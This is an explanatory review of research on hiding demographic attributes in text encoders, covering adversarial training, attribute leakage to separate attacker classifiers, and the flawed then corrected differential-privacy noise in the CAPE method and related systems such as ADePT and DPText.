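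Overfitting could also have explained the leakage, if the encoder and the adversary had removed the attribute only from the training tweets. An attacker trained and tested on those tweets should then fail to recover it. Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90 percent of the training tweets and tested them on the other 10 percent. Accuracy ranged from 58.1 percent for gender to 64.3 percent for race with mention detection, so the attribute had survived in the training data as well.

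### How the adversary can guess while the vectors leak

An adversary's score describes one classifier at one moment. Write A(φ) for the loss of a classifier with parameters φ on a frozen encoder's vectors. When two classes are equally common, the information that the vectors hold about the attribute is

log 2 − min over φ of A(φ),

where the minimum runs over all possible classifiers. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, derive this relation for image encoders. The adversary supplies a single φ, and its loss cannot be lower than the minimum, so log 2 − A(φ) is only a lower bound on the leak. An adversary that gives both classes a probability of one half has a loss of log 2, and the bound is then zero. That bound holds for every encoder, including one that reveals the attribute completely.

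If the encoder stayed fixed, the adversary would eventually approach the minimum. But the encoder changes after every step, so the adversary can stay far behind. Suppose, for example, that an encoder outputs two numbers. The first carries the star rating. The second is +1 for women and −1 for men, but the encoder can swap the signs. The adversary predicts gender from the sign of the second number. At each step, the adversary adopts the rule that would have been right at the previous step, while the encoder adopts the signs that would have fooled the adversary's previous rule.

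| Step | Second number for women | Adversary answers "woman" when it is | Adversary's accuracy | New attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | positive | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | −1 | positive | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | −1 | negative | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | +1 | negative | 0% | 100% |

Step 5 is the same as step 1, so the cycle repeats forever. The adversary averages 50 percent accuracy. Yet whenever training stops, a new attacker can learn which sign means "woman" from one or two labelled examples, and is then always right. The main task is unaffected because the rating is stored in the other number.

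A real adversary's accuracy hovers near 50 percent rather than swinging between 0 and 100. The example can also produce this if half the texts carry gender in the second number and the other half in a third, with the two cycles one step apart. At every step, the adversary is then right about one half of the texts and wrong about the other.

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, found such circling in a game between an encoder, an adversary and a main-task classifier, each with one weight. With the main-task weight at zero, the other two weights circled the balance point without settling on it. They did settle when the encoder was trained to make the adversary give every class equal probability, rather than to make it wrong.

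Rewarding the encoder for the adversary's wrong answers has also failed in full-sized networks. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried penalising the encoder for the probability that the adversary gave to the correct class. With two classes, the encoder learned to make the adversary predict the wrong one, and a separate classifier could still retrieve the attribute. The objective printed in the CAPE paper also rewards wrong answers, so it runs the same risk. To avoid this, Pittaluga and colleagues train the encoder toward the opposite of the adversary's current prediction, right or wrong, which lowers the adversary's confidence in either answer.

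Accuracy well below 50 percent is also a leak, because anyone can reverse a classifier's answers. Two of the attackers in the table above scored 42.8 percent on gender and 43.7 percent on age. Reversing every answer gives 57.2 and 56.3 percent, and Elazar and Goldberg count the original scores as no better for privacy than scores above 50.

Elazar and Goldberg did not test whether a lagging adversary caused the gap in their experiments. Their results are consistent with that explanation, but also with the adversary getting stuck early in training and never recovering.

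### Whether the attackers work on other people

The training and test tweets for gender and age came from a random split of one collection by 436 people. Because the collection had many tweets from each person, an attacker might score above chance by learning the topics and habits of particular writers, rather than anything that holds for men and women in general. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019), by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, examined this possibility.

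They repeated the mention-detection experiments and trained attackers on the PAN16 tweets as before. They then tested the attackers on PAN16 authors who were not in the training data, on two other sets of tweets, and on blogs, hotel reviews and other social media posts. Every test set was balanced. The table gives the attackers' accuracy in percent.

| Test texts | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
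|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors from PAN16 | 67.86 | 53.45 | 56.79 | 53.74 |
| 100 other Twitter authors | not tested | not tested | 50.92 | 52.57 |
| Crowdflower tweets | not tested | not tested | 51.63 | 50.74 |
| Blogs | 50.63 | 55.12 | 50.85 | 49.95 |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03 | 50.26 | 50.44 | 49.28 |
| Other social media | 50.32 | 50.16 | 50.34 | 48.34 |

Outside PAN16, the attackers mostly failed, even against encoders with no defence. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample of data, and that the 2018 experiments had not shown a general bias in the encoders. They recommend testing attackers on new samples and other kinds of text.

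The criticism weakens the gender and age results, but a good part of them still holds. On new authors from the same collection, the attackers still beat chance by more than three points after adversarial training, and Barrett and colleagues mark both scores as statistically significant. The score of 55.12 percent for age on blogs is also significant and is higher than the score against the undefended encoder.

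When an attacker trained on PAN16 tweets fails on a new kind of text, the vectors may contain nothing about the attribute, or they may contain it in a form the attacker does not detect. Someone who wanted to profile hotel reviewers would train an attacker on hotel reviews. Barrett and colleagues did not train new attackers on the other collections, so their results are better evidence of whether one attacker can be reused than of what the vectors contain.

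The follow-up did not cover race, which had the largest leaks in 2018. DIAL has 2.8 million users, which makes it much harder for an attacker to benefit from recognising individuals. Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as separate from the 2018 paper's main point that adversarial training does not always remove bias.

### Later adversaries and newer encoders

If the adversary lags behind the encoder, one remedy is to train it more. *Balancing out Bias* (2021) trained its adversary for 60 passes through the data for every pass of the main model. Han and colleagues instead tried to make an ensemble of adversaries more varied. They had found that adversaries with different starting weights tend to learn the same thing, and that going from three to eight made little difference. So they added a penalty that grows when the hidden layers of two adversaries overlap, to push the adversaries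 to detect the attribute in different ways.

On race-labelled tweets, the varied ensemble made the sentiment classifier fairer. The gap between the two groups in how often the classifier recognised positive cases was 31.8 points without a defence, 12.0 with an ordinary ensemble and 8.4 with the varied one. But neither ensemble hid race any better than the single adversary had. Predictions became fairer even though a linear attacker could still identify race with 84.5 percent accuracy against the varied ensemble and 85.3 percent against the ordinary one.

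Han and colleagues had kept their pretrained encoder fixed, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues let the whole encoder change. They added a small network on top of BERT, a pretrained language model, to remove attribute information from its output, and trained both to make the adversary uncertain. On DIAL, a separate classifier's margin over chance fell from 31.2 points to 8.2, while sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4 to 72.9 percent. The best ensemble of 2018 had cut a margin of 14.5 points to 4.8. The newer method removed more, but its stronger encoder leaked more both before and after training. On PAN16, the classifier fell to within 0.8 points of chance for gender and 4.7 for age, and mention detection was almost unaffected.

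The same paper proves that training converges without leaking the attribute, but the proof assumes an adversary that predicts the attribute as well as possible from the cleaned vectors. The gap that Elazar and Goldberg found suggests that real adversaries often fall short of this.

Separate attackers have since become a common test. FEDERATE, a 2022 method that adds noise to adversarially trained encoders, was also tested with them, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still uses the DIAL tweets and tests its results with classifiers trained afterwards.

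Liu and colleagues applied gradient reversal to a much larger model in 2026. Their hospital summariser was a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, and they trained the adversary on one vector, the model's internal state at the last word of the prompt. They trained new attackers to predict the patient's recorded race from that vector. The five classes were equally common, so guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. They saved the model at intervals and trained a separate linear attacker on each version. They chose a version by testing these attackers on held-out patients, instead of using the adversary's score to decide when to stop training.

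Against the chosen version, trained for 1,200 steps with λ = 0.02, a linear attacker scored 20.3 percent and a small neural network scored 20.6 percent. The summaries were nearly as good as without an adversary. But little information leaked even without one, since the same attackers scored only 23.0 and 21.9 percent against a model fine-tuned with no adversary. The protection also didn't last, and after 2,000 steps the attackers were back at 22.7 and 22.8 percent. Raising λ to 0.5 roughly halved the standard score for summary quality, which measures overlap with a reference text, and still left the attackers at 22.8 and 22.5 percent.

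Race also remained in a vector that the adversary had not targeted, the average of the model's internal states over the whole prompt. Attackers that read this average scored between 27 and 33 percent against the chosen version. Liu and colleagues then trained a stronger adversary against the average, but a linear attacker still scored 30.8 percent on the least leaky version they could find.

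## How CAPE works, and the mistake in its noise

Adversarial training protects a vector only against classifiers that resemble the adversary, and new attackers have repeatedly found what the adversary missed. CAPE therefore also adds random noise to the vector. With enough noise, there is a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn. The first version of CAPE added too little noise. Plant and colleagues took their noise formula from an earlier paper, and for the vectors they used, it gave hundreds of times less noise than the stated guarantee requires.

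### From a review to a noisy vector

CAPE's main task is to predict the star rating of British Trustpilot reviews. One training step runs as follows:

1. BERT produces a vector for every token, which is a word or a piece of a word. In the standard base version of BERT, each vector has 768 numbers. CAPE averages the token vectors to get one vector for the whole review.
2. A normalisation step rescales this vector so that its numbers stay within known limits.
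3. A noise layer adds an independent random number to each of the 768 coordinates.
4. Two further network layers process the noisy vector. From their output, a main-task classifier predicts the rating, and an adversary predicts one sensitive attribute (gender, location or age group).
5. Both gradients flow back to the encoder, the adversary's through a gradient reversal layer.

The protection depends on two settings, the adversary's weight, λ, and the noise parameter, ε (epsilon). A smaller ε means more noise. The main experiments used ε = 0.1 and λ = 1. Plant and colleagues chose the other settings, such as the learning rate and the number of hidden units, by searching for the values that gave the best rating predictions, so the search did not take privacy into account.

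The paper describes both a reversal layer and a loss that rewards the adversary's wrong answers, although either would be enough alone. In their 2022 follow-up, *You Are What You Write*, Plant and colleagues say that they simply flip the sign of the gradient, so the experiments probably used ordinary gradient reversal.

The noise is there for general protection. It needs no labels and blurs everything in the vector equally, including the rating and facts about the writer that the defender never thought of. The adversary pushes the encoder to remove one named attribute and leave the rest, but it needs labels for that attribute and comes with no guarantee. It has no effect on ε, which depends only on the normalisation and the noise.

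According to the follow-up, the noise is added between BERT and the layers after it. If BERT stays fixed during training, adversarial training can change only the layers after the noise. Someone who intercepts the noisy vector before it reaches those layers would then be hindered by the noise but not by the adversarial training.

(An unrelated method by Wu, Dai and colleagues (2025), which alters the prompts that people send to language models, is also called Cape.)

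### Local differential privacy and the Laplace mechanism

Differential privacy comes in two main forms. In the central form, a trusted organisation collects everyone's data and adds noise to whatever it publishes. In the local form, each user adds noise before sending anything, so users don't have to trust anyone else with their exact data. CAPE uses the local form because the server that receives the vector may be the threat.

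Maheshwari, Denis and colleagues (2022), in *Fair NLP Models with Differentially Private Text Encoders*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure M satisfies local differential privacy with parameter ε if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output o,

P(M(x) = o) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = o).

For continuous outputs such as noisy vectors, P stands for a probability density. The two inputs can be any two texts, so a teenager's complaint and a pensioner's thank-you must produce any given noisy vector with nearly the same density. At ε = 0.1, one density can be at most 10.5 percent higher than the other, because e^0.1 is 1.105. At ε = 0 they are equal, and the output contains no information about the text.

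How much noise this takes depends on how far apart the vectors of two texts can be before the noise is added. The largest possible distance is called the sensitivity, written Δ. Distance here means the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates. For example, the L1 distance between (0.2, 0.9) and (0.5, 0.4) is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8.

The Laplace mechanism adds an independent draw from the Laplace distribution to each coordinate. The density of that distribution at t is

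(1 / 2b) × e^(−|t| / b),

which peaks at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The scale b is also the average size of a draw, ignoring its sign. The mechanism sets b = Δ/ε, so a larger sensitivity or a smaller ε means more noise.

Suppose a representation is a single number between 0 and 1. Its sensitivity is 1, so for ε = 1 the noise has scale 1. If the noisy output is 0.3, its density is 0.370 if the true number was 0, and 0.248 if it was 1. The ratio of the larger density to the smaller is 1.49, which is below the limit of e, or about 2.72. The ratio equals the limit for outputs below 0 or above 1, and never exceeds it.

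For a vector with D coordinates, the noise draws are independent, so the ratios for the separate coordinates multiply and their exponents add up:

P(o | x) / P(o | x′) = exp( [ sum over i of ( |oᵢ − x′ᵢ| − |oᵢ − xᵢ| ) ] / b ).

Each term in the sum is at most |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| by the triangle inequality. The sum is therefore at most the L1 distance between the two vectors, which is at most Δ. With b = Δ/ε, the ratio is at most e^(Δ/b) = e^ε, as the definition requires.

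Any result later computed from the noisy vector, such as a predicted rating or a guess about gender, has the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the text again. The guarantee doesn't cover the people whose reviews trained the encoder, and Maheshwari and colleagues assume that the training data are public.

### What ε means for guessing an attribute

The definition compares two texts, but an attacker wants to know something about the writer. The step from one to the other is short. Given that the writer is a woman, the probability of a noisy vector o is an average over all the texts that women might write:

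P(o | woman) = sum over x of P(x | woman) × P(o | x).

The average for men has the same form but different weights. Let m be the smallest value of P(o | x) for any text. By the definition, P(o | x) is at most e^ε × m for every text. Both averages therefore lie between m and e^ε × m, so neither can be more than e^ε times the other. This bound holds no matter how differently men and women write, as long as the output depends on the writer only through the text.

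By Bayes' rule, an attacker who sees o should update as follows:

P(woman | o) / P(man | o) = [ P(woman) / P(man) ] × [ P(o | woman) / P(o | man) ].

The last factor lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so one noisy vector can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. This argument does not depend on any property of gender, so the same limit holds for age, location, health and any other fact about the writer. The noise can therefore protect attributes that nobody listed.

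If half the writers are women, the odds start at 1 and can rise to at most e^ε. Neither an attacker's confidence in a guess nor their accuracy can then exceed e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

| ε | Largest change in the odds (e^ε) | Best possible accuracy on a 50/50 attribute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 50.25% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 62.2% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
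| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

*Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (Lyu, He and Li, 2020), the source of CAPE's noise, says that ε should be below 10 for reasonable privacy and treats values up to 1 as fairly strict. However, an ε of 10 allows an attacker to guess an attribute with up to 99.995 percent accuracy. An attacker can reach that limit only if the vectors of the two groups' texts are as far apart as possible, and real groups overlap a great deal. A large ε therefore guarantees almost no protection, but an actual attack may still fail.

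When one group is more common, an attacker's maximum accuracy is that group's share or the figure in the table, whichever is higher. One gender wrote 58.8 percent of the British reviews that Coavoux and colleagues used. At a true ε of 0.1 the table gives 52.5 percent, so no attacker could be more accurate than one who always guesses the more common gender.

The ceiling also rises with each vector a person sends. If each vector gets fresh noise, the limits on the odds multiply, so n reviews by one customer have a combined ε of up to n times the single value. Fifty reviews at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 5, which allows up to 99.3 percent accuracy.

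The same limit applies to the main task, because the server also has to infer the star rating from the noisy vector. At a true ε of 0.1, the server could do no better than always predicting the most common rating, if that rating is at least 11 percent more common than any other. A defender who wants useful rating predictions therefore has to accept a much larger ε or a weaker definition of privacy. A method that appears to predict well from single texts at an ε of 0.1 probably has a mistake in its noise.

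### Scaling each coordinate does not bound the whole vector

An encoder's output has no natural limits, so it has no known sensitivity until something confines it. Lyu and colleagues confined it by rescaling each vector x so that its smallest coordinate becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1:

x ← (x − min x) / (max x − min x).

Each coordinate can then differ by at most 1 between two texts, so they concluded that Δ = 1 and added noise of scale 1/ε. The first version of CAPE used the same rescaling, Δ and noise.

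But a limit of 1 for each coordinate is not a limit of 1 for the vector. Maheshwari and colleagues found the error and gave a pair of vectors that expose it:

(0, 1, 1, …, 1) and (1, 0, 0, …, 0).

Both are possible results of the rescaling, since each contains a 0 and a 1. They differ by 1 in every coordinate, so their L1 distance is D, the number of coordinates. The sensitivity is therefore D, and the noise should have had scale D/ε. With noise of scale 1/ε, the proof above gives a limit of e^(Dε) instead of e^ε. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore conclude that every reported ε should be multiplied by D.

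For BERT's 768 coordinates, a claimed ε of 0.1 is really 76.8. An ε of 0.1 would limit any attacker to 52.5 percent accuracy on an evenly split attribute, but an ε of 76.8 allows accuracy within one part in 10³³ of 100 percent. The strictest setting Plant and colleagues tried, ε = 0.01, was really 7.68, which still allows 99.95 percent accuracy.

The rescaling came from a 2015 paper by Shokri and Shmatikov on privacy-preserving deep learning. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that Shokri and Shmatikov increased the noise in proportion to the number of values a user sends, a step that Lyu and colleagues left out.

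Habernal (2022), in *How reparametrization trick broke differentially-private text representation learning*, proposed a test for faulty noise. It adds noise to a vector of either all zeros or all ones, rounds each noisy coordinate to 0 or 1, and uses a majority vote to guess the original vector. The same test works on the pair above if the first coordinate is reversed. At a claimed ε of 0.1, the noise has scale 10, and a single coordinate identifies the vector correctly 52.4 percent of the time. This is within the 52.5 percent limit for that ε, so the privacy claim would hold for a vector with one coordinate. But with 768 independent votes, the majority is right about 91 percent of the time, far above the limit, so the protection fails.

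Real texts may never produce vectors as far apart as this pair, in which case the noise protects them better than the worst case suggests. Lyu and colleagues also use a weaker definition than usual, which requires near-equal probabilities only when two texts differ by a single word. But neither point justifies setting Δ = 1, which would require proof that the total change across all 768 coordinates never exceeds 1, an average of only 0.0013 per coordinate. The rescaling does not ensure this, even when only one word changes.

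Lyu and colleagues also proposed deleting a random share μ of the words before encoding, which lowers ε to

ε′ = ln[ (1 − μ)e^ε + μ ].

When the method deletes half the words, ε falls by at most ln 2, or 0.69, which matters only when ε is small. An ε of 1 falls to 0.62, but if the real ε is 768, the formula gives 767.3.

Lyu and colleagues' accuracy figures were a sign that something was wrong. On American Trustpilot reviews, their model predicted the rating with 85.4 to 85.9 percent accuracy at every ε from 0.05 to 5, although the noise varied by a factor of 100. Without noise, the accuracy was 85.5 percent. They called the result surprising and suggested that BERT's training makes it resistant to noise.

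The same paper's results on blog posts are harder to explain this way. At ε = 0.05, the printed algorithm adds noise of scale 20. Even an ideal classifier could then tell two vectors apart only about 76 percent of the time, and only if they were as far apart as the rescaling allows. The blog task had ten topics, the most common of which covered 34 percent of the posts. Just separating that topic from the others would produce errors on at least 0.34 × 0.49, or 17 percent, of the posts, where 0.49 is the smallest possible sum of the error rates on the two groups. No classifier could therefore have been right about more than roughly 83 percent of the posts, yet the reported accuracy was 96.7 percent. The experiments probably did not add the noise that the algorithm prescribes, which would be a separate problem from the wrong sensitivity.

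### Two other text encoders with faulty noise

Around the same time, Habernal, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Darmstadt, found different errors in two other text methods presented as differentially private. One was ADePT, a system from Amazon Alexa researchers that turns a sentence into a vector, adds noise, and generates a new sentence from the noisy vector.

*When differential privacy meets NLP* (Habernal, 2021) showed that ADePT calculates sensitivity with the wrong measure of distance. ADePT shortens every vector to a Euclidean length, or L2 norm, of at most C, where the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared coordinates. The Euclidean distance between two such vectors is at most 2C, and ADePT used 2C as the sensitivity. But the Laplace mechanism needs the L1 distance, which can be larger. In two dimensions, the vectors (2C/3, 2C/3) and (−2C/3, −2C/3)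 both satisfy the length limit, but their L1 distance is 8C/3.

With n coordinates, the L1 distance can reach 2C√n, so ADePT's noise was too small by a factor of √n, or about 6 to 32 for vectors with 32 to 1,024 coordinates. CAPE's first version had a larger error, a factor of n.

Habernal also checked whether the problem affected ordinary pairs or only extreme ones. The trained model was not available, so he drew 10,000 random vectors in place of its outputs, shortened them as ADePT does, and measured the distances between pairs. When he drew the vectors uniformly from between −C and C, almost every pair was already too far apart at 32 coordinates for the claimed guarantee to hold. He suggested either limiting the L1 norm or using the correct sensitivity, and expected the extra noise from either fix to worsen results on later tasks.

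The other method, DPText by Beigi and colleagues, learns how much noise to add during training. Habernal found its error in the random draws. A standard way to produce Laplace noise is to draw a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 and apply a formula containing a logarithm. DPText's published description used this formula with a random number between 0 and 1. The formula then gives positive noise for numbers below 0.5 and no valid result for numbers above 0.5, because it takes the logarithm of a negative number.

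If the noise can never be negative, a noisy output of 0.1 could have come from a true value of 0 but not from a true value of 1. An attacker who sees 0.1 can therefore rule out 1, so the privacy guarantee does not hold for any finite ε. Habernal confirmed the formulas with DPText's developers, but the source code was not public.

He then ran the voting test on both methods and on a correct Laplace mechanism, with 10 million runs for each of the two starting vectors. The correct mechanism stayed within its limit at every size up to 128 coordinates. ADePT's loss grew quickly with the number of coordinates, and DPText exceeded its limit at every size. A mechanism that passes the test may still fail against a better attack. But the test requires no access to the original texts, and it could have detected the error in CAPE's noise before publication.

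### Dividing by the L1 norm

Maheshwari and colleagues corrected the noise as part of FEDERATE, their own combination of noise and adversarial training. They replaced the rescaling with division by the L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of all the coordinates:

x ← x / ‖x‖₁.

Every vector then has an L1 norm of exactly 1. By the triangle inequality, the distance between any two of them is

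‖x − x′‖₁ ≤ ‖x‖₁ + ‖x′‖₁ = 2.

So Δ = 2, whatever the number of coordinates. With noise of scale b = 2/ε on each coordinate, the earlier proof applies without changes, and the ratio of probabilities is at most e^(2/b) = e^ε. The proof makes no assumption about how the encoder works or how it was trained, so training an adversary alongside it does not affect the guarantee.

A defender could also have kept the original rescaling and used noise of scale D/ε. For BERT at ε = 0.1, that scale is 7,680, on numbers between 0 and 1. Dividing by the L1 norm instead lowers the scale to 20, but it also shrinks the numbers. The absolute values of the 768 coordinates then add up to 1, so they average 0.0013, and the noise is about 15,000 times as large as a typical coordinate. The correction makes the guarantee true, but a small ε still requires noise much larger than the coordinates.

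How much information survives the noise depends on how the encoder arranges it. Suppose an encoder has to signal one of two ratings at ε = 0.1. If it puts everything into one coordinate, as +1 for satisfied customers and −1 for dissatisfied ones, the sign of the noisy coordinate is right 52.4 percent of the time, close to the maximum of 52.5 percent. If it spreads the same total difference evenly over all 768 coordinates, even an ideal classifier is right only about 50.07 percent of the time. An encoder that adapts to the noise during training could therefore do better than a fixed one by concentrating what the main task needs in a few coordinates. The original rescaling instead favored spreading information out, because each additional coordinate could add as much signal as the last.

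Plant and colleagues accepted the correction. The ACL Anthology, the online archive for research on language processing, lists two versions of their paper. In the second, they describe the mistake, credit Maheshwari and colleagues with finding it, divide by the L1 norm, and add noise of scale 2/ε. Plant and colleagues also reran the experiments that used noise and moved the old results to an appendix. An ε of 0.1 therefore means noise of scale 20 on very small coordinates in the main text, but noise of scale 10 on coordinates between 0 and 1 in the appendix.

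Their follow-up study came out in April 2022, shortly before the correction. It compares CAPE with other defences on reviews in several languages. It still rescales each coordinate to between 0 and 1 and sets the sensitivity to 1, so its stated ε of 0.1 for CAPE and for noise alone also has to be multiplied by the number of coordinates in the vector.

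## What CAPE's published scores show

In the experiments that Plant and colleagues reran with the corrected noise, a classifier learns practically nothing about the reviewer's gender, location or age. But the rating classifier does no better than one that gives every review the same rating.

### Four encoders, three attributes

The data were 50,000 British Trustpilot reviews, split into 28,000 for training, 7,000 for validation and 15,000 for testing. The sensitive attributes were gender (two classes), year of birth (six groups of about equal size) and location (five areas, each several hundred kilometres across).

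Plant and colleagues compared an undefended encoder with encoders defended by an adversary, by noise, and by both. They set ε to 0.1 and λ to 1, and averaged four runs. They call the classifier that predicts the attribute the "attacker", but it may have been the adversary itself, so "attribute classifier" is a safer name. The table gives accuracies in percent, with a range where the rating accuracy differed across the three attributes.

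| Encoder | Rating | Gender | Location | Age group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81.6–82.0 | 65.9 | 85.3 | 23.4 |
| Adversary only | 81.7–82.4 | 63.2 | 84.6 | 18.8 |
| Noise only | 74.4 | 60.5 | 85.2 | 17.9 |
| CAPE (both) | 74.6 | 60.3 | 84.4 | 17.7 |

CAPE has the lowest score for each of the three attributes, and Plant and colleagues conclude that it protects privacy better than adversarial training or noise alone. But its lead over noise alone is 0.2 points for gender and age and 0.8 for location. The gender lead is smaller than the sampling error in a single run of 15,000 reviews, which is about 0.8 points either way.

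According to the corrected paper's abstract, CAPE achieves "approximately a 3% reduction in attacker performance" compared with the best existing method. That figure fits the original results, which used the faulty noise, but not the corrected ones. The next table compares CAPE's F1 score with the lowest F1 among the other defences.

| Attribute | Original noise, best other / CAPE | Reduction | Corrected noise, best other / CAPE | Reduction |
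|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.752 / 0.733 | 2.6% | 0.752 / 0.751 | 0.1% |
| Location | 0.781 / 0.756 | 3.2% | 0.783 / 0.780 | 0.4% |
| Age group | 0.053 / 0.052 | 0.9% | 0.054 / 0.053 | about 2% |

Even CAPE's original advantage depended on which score was used. In the first version of the paper, Plant and colleagues reported only F1, on the grounds that accuracy can mislead when classes are unequal. The accuracies they published later show that, with the original noise, adding the adversary made gender slightly easier to predict. The gender classifier was right 62.0 percent of the time against CAPE and 61.0 percent against noise alone.

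### The scores of a classifier that ignores the vector

Plant and colleagues do not compare these scores with those of a constant predictor. The comparison below is a separate calculation from their published numbers, and it rests on two inferences because the paper gives neither class sizes nor the type of F1 average. The first is that, in each row, the most common class's share of the examples equals the accuracy. The second is that F1 is weighted by class size for rating, location and age, and is the F1 of the most common class for gender.

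| Prediction | Accuracy | Reported F1 | Constant predictor's F1 at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, noise only | 74.4% | 0.635 | 0.635 |
| Rating, CAPE | 74.6% | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Age group, noise only | 17.9% | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Age group, CAPE | 17.7% | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Gender, noise only | 60.5% | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| Gender, CAPE | 60.3% | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Location, no defence | 85.3% | 0.785 | 0.785 |
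| Location, noise only | 85.2% | 0.783 | 0.784 |
| Rating, no defence | 82.0% | 0.772 | 0.739 |
| Gender, no defence | 65.9% | 0.762 | 0.794 |
| Age group, no defence | 23.4% | 0.210 | 0.089 |

In the first eight rows, the reported F1 is within 0.001 of the constant predictor's. The last three rows show that a classifier that uses the vector gets a different F1 from a constant predictor with the same accuracy. Eight such close matches are hard to explain unless the classifiers gave nearly every review the same answer.

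Other evidence supports the inferred class shares. Coavoux and colleagues used British reviews from the same collection, in which the most common rating made up 77.1 percent and the more common gender 58.8 percent. The six age groups were meant to be equal in size, so the largest should hold a little over a sixth of the writers.

The 85 percent for location arises because most of the British population lives in one cell of the standard worldwide grid that Plant and colleagues used. That cell runs from the Greenwich meridian to beyond the west coast of Ireland, and from the south coast of England to just north of Edinburgh. Plant and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who calls bad service "shite" may be Scottish, but their location classes put Glasgow and Edinburgh in the same class as Manchester and Cardiff.

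The small spread between runs supports the same conclusion. The standard deviation of the rating F1 under noise alone was 0.00005, while changing one answer among the 15,000 test reviews shifts accuracy by 0.00007. Four networks trained from different random starts rarely agree so closely unless they all converge on the same answer.

Without a defence, the attacker's classifier beats the constant predictor by about 5.4 points for gender and 5.5 for age, but not for location. Plant and colleagues, by contrast, write that the attacker predicts gender and location effectively and age barely better than chance. The location scores show no sign of a leak that a defence could remove. With the adversary alone, and with CAPE, location accuracy falls slightly below the constant predictor's, probably because the classifier sometimes predicted a rarer area and was usually wrong when it did.

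The adversary alone did better than the headline comparison suggests. It halved the margin for gender, from 5.4 points to 2.7, and cut the margin for age from 5.5 to 0.9, without lowering rating accuracy. How much these results can be trusted depends on which classifier produced the scores.

The loss of accuracy from the noise, by contrast, is larger than it looks. The noise lowered rating accuracy from 82.0 to 74.6 percent, which removed nearly all of the encoder's lead of about 7.6 points over always predicting the most common rating. The server could have predicted ratings about as well without receiving anything from a customer's phone.

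### Why the rating classifier could not do better

Better training would not have helped, because the corrected noise makes a useful prediction impossible at these settings. Call the most common rating c and any other rating r. A classifier can beat the constant predictor only if, for some noisy vector o, r is more probable than c:

P(r) × P(o | r) > P(c) × P(o | c).

Under the guarantee, P(o | r) is at most e^ε times P(o | c). If c makes up 74.4 percent of the reviews, P(r) is at most 0.256. The inequality therefore requires

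e^ε > 0.744 / 0.256 = 2.91, or ε > 1.07.

Plant and colleagues tested ε at 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, all below this threshold. They reported rating accuracies from 74.1 to 74.9 percent, and the differences are within sampling error.

The threshold of 1.07 assumes the most favourable case, in which all the remaining reviews share one other rating. If the second most common rating had only half of those reviews, ε would have to exceed 1.76. The conclusion at ε = 1 depends on the inferred share, because the threshold drops to 1 if the most common rating makes up 73.1 percent of reviews and the rest all share one rating. The conclusion at ε = 0.5 would change only if the most common rating's share were below 62.2 percent.

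The same reasoning applies to gender. If one gender wrote 60.5 percent of the reviews, no attacker can do better than always guessing that gender unless ε exceeds 0.43. At ε = 0.1, the noise alone therefore limits every attacker to 60.5 percent accuracy, which leaves nothing for adversarial training to remove. An experiment at this setting cannot show whether combining the two defences helps.

The adversary could matter as a second defence at a larger ε. The guarantee stops ruling out successful guesses about gender at ε = 0.43, but it rules out any useful prediction of the rating until ε reaches 1.07. Gender may therefore leak at any ε large enough to allow useful predictions of the rating. The CAPE paper has no results in that range with the correct noise.

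The original results show that this much noise can make a classifier fail even when the guarantee doesn't ensure that it will. Although the faulty noise had a true ε of 76.8, rating accuracy in the original main table was 74.4 to 74.9 percent, again with F1 scores close to the constant predictor's. The random numbers averaged ten times the full range of each coordinate in magnitude, and the network apparently did not learn to combine 768 weak signals. A different classifier or more training data might have done so, though no classifier could under the corrected noise.

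### One setting, six different results

Plant and colleagues also varied ε and λ one at a time, with gender as the attribute, so the combination ε = 0.1 and λ = 1 appears three times in each version of the results.

| Experiment | Noise | Rating accuracy | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | original | 74.9 | 62.0 |
| Varying ε | original | 84.6 | 49.8 |
| Varying λ | original | 83.9 | 49.8 |
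| Main comparison | corrected | 74.6 | 60.3 |
| Varying ε | corrected | 74.7 | 60.3 |
| Varying λ | corrected | 74.0 | 58.4 |

Scores in the original experiments differ by about ten points for rating and twelve for gender, most likely because the experiments used different samples of reviews. When the original experiments varied ε and λ, all eight rating scores were within 0.001 of what a constant predictor would score on a sample where about 84 or 85 percent of reviews share one rating. The gender scores are close to those of a classifier that always predicts the same gender on a sample where the two are equally common.

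Plant and colleagues seem to have switched the corrected experiments to the main comparison's sample, but they kept the old undefended baseline of 87.3 percent for the rating and 72.3 percent for gender. A reader who compares the rows would conclude that noise at ε = 0.1 lowers rating accuracy by 12.6 points and gender accuracy by 12. In the main comparison, where the undefended encoder scored 82.0 and 65.9 percent, the drops are 7.4 and 5.6 points.

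Even with the corrected noise, the same setting gave gender accuracies of 60.3 and 58.4 percent. This 1.9-point difference is larger than any difference between CAPE and noise alone in the main comparison.

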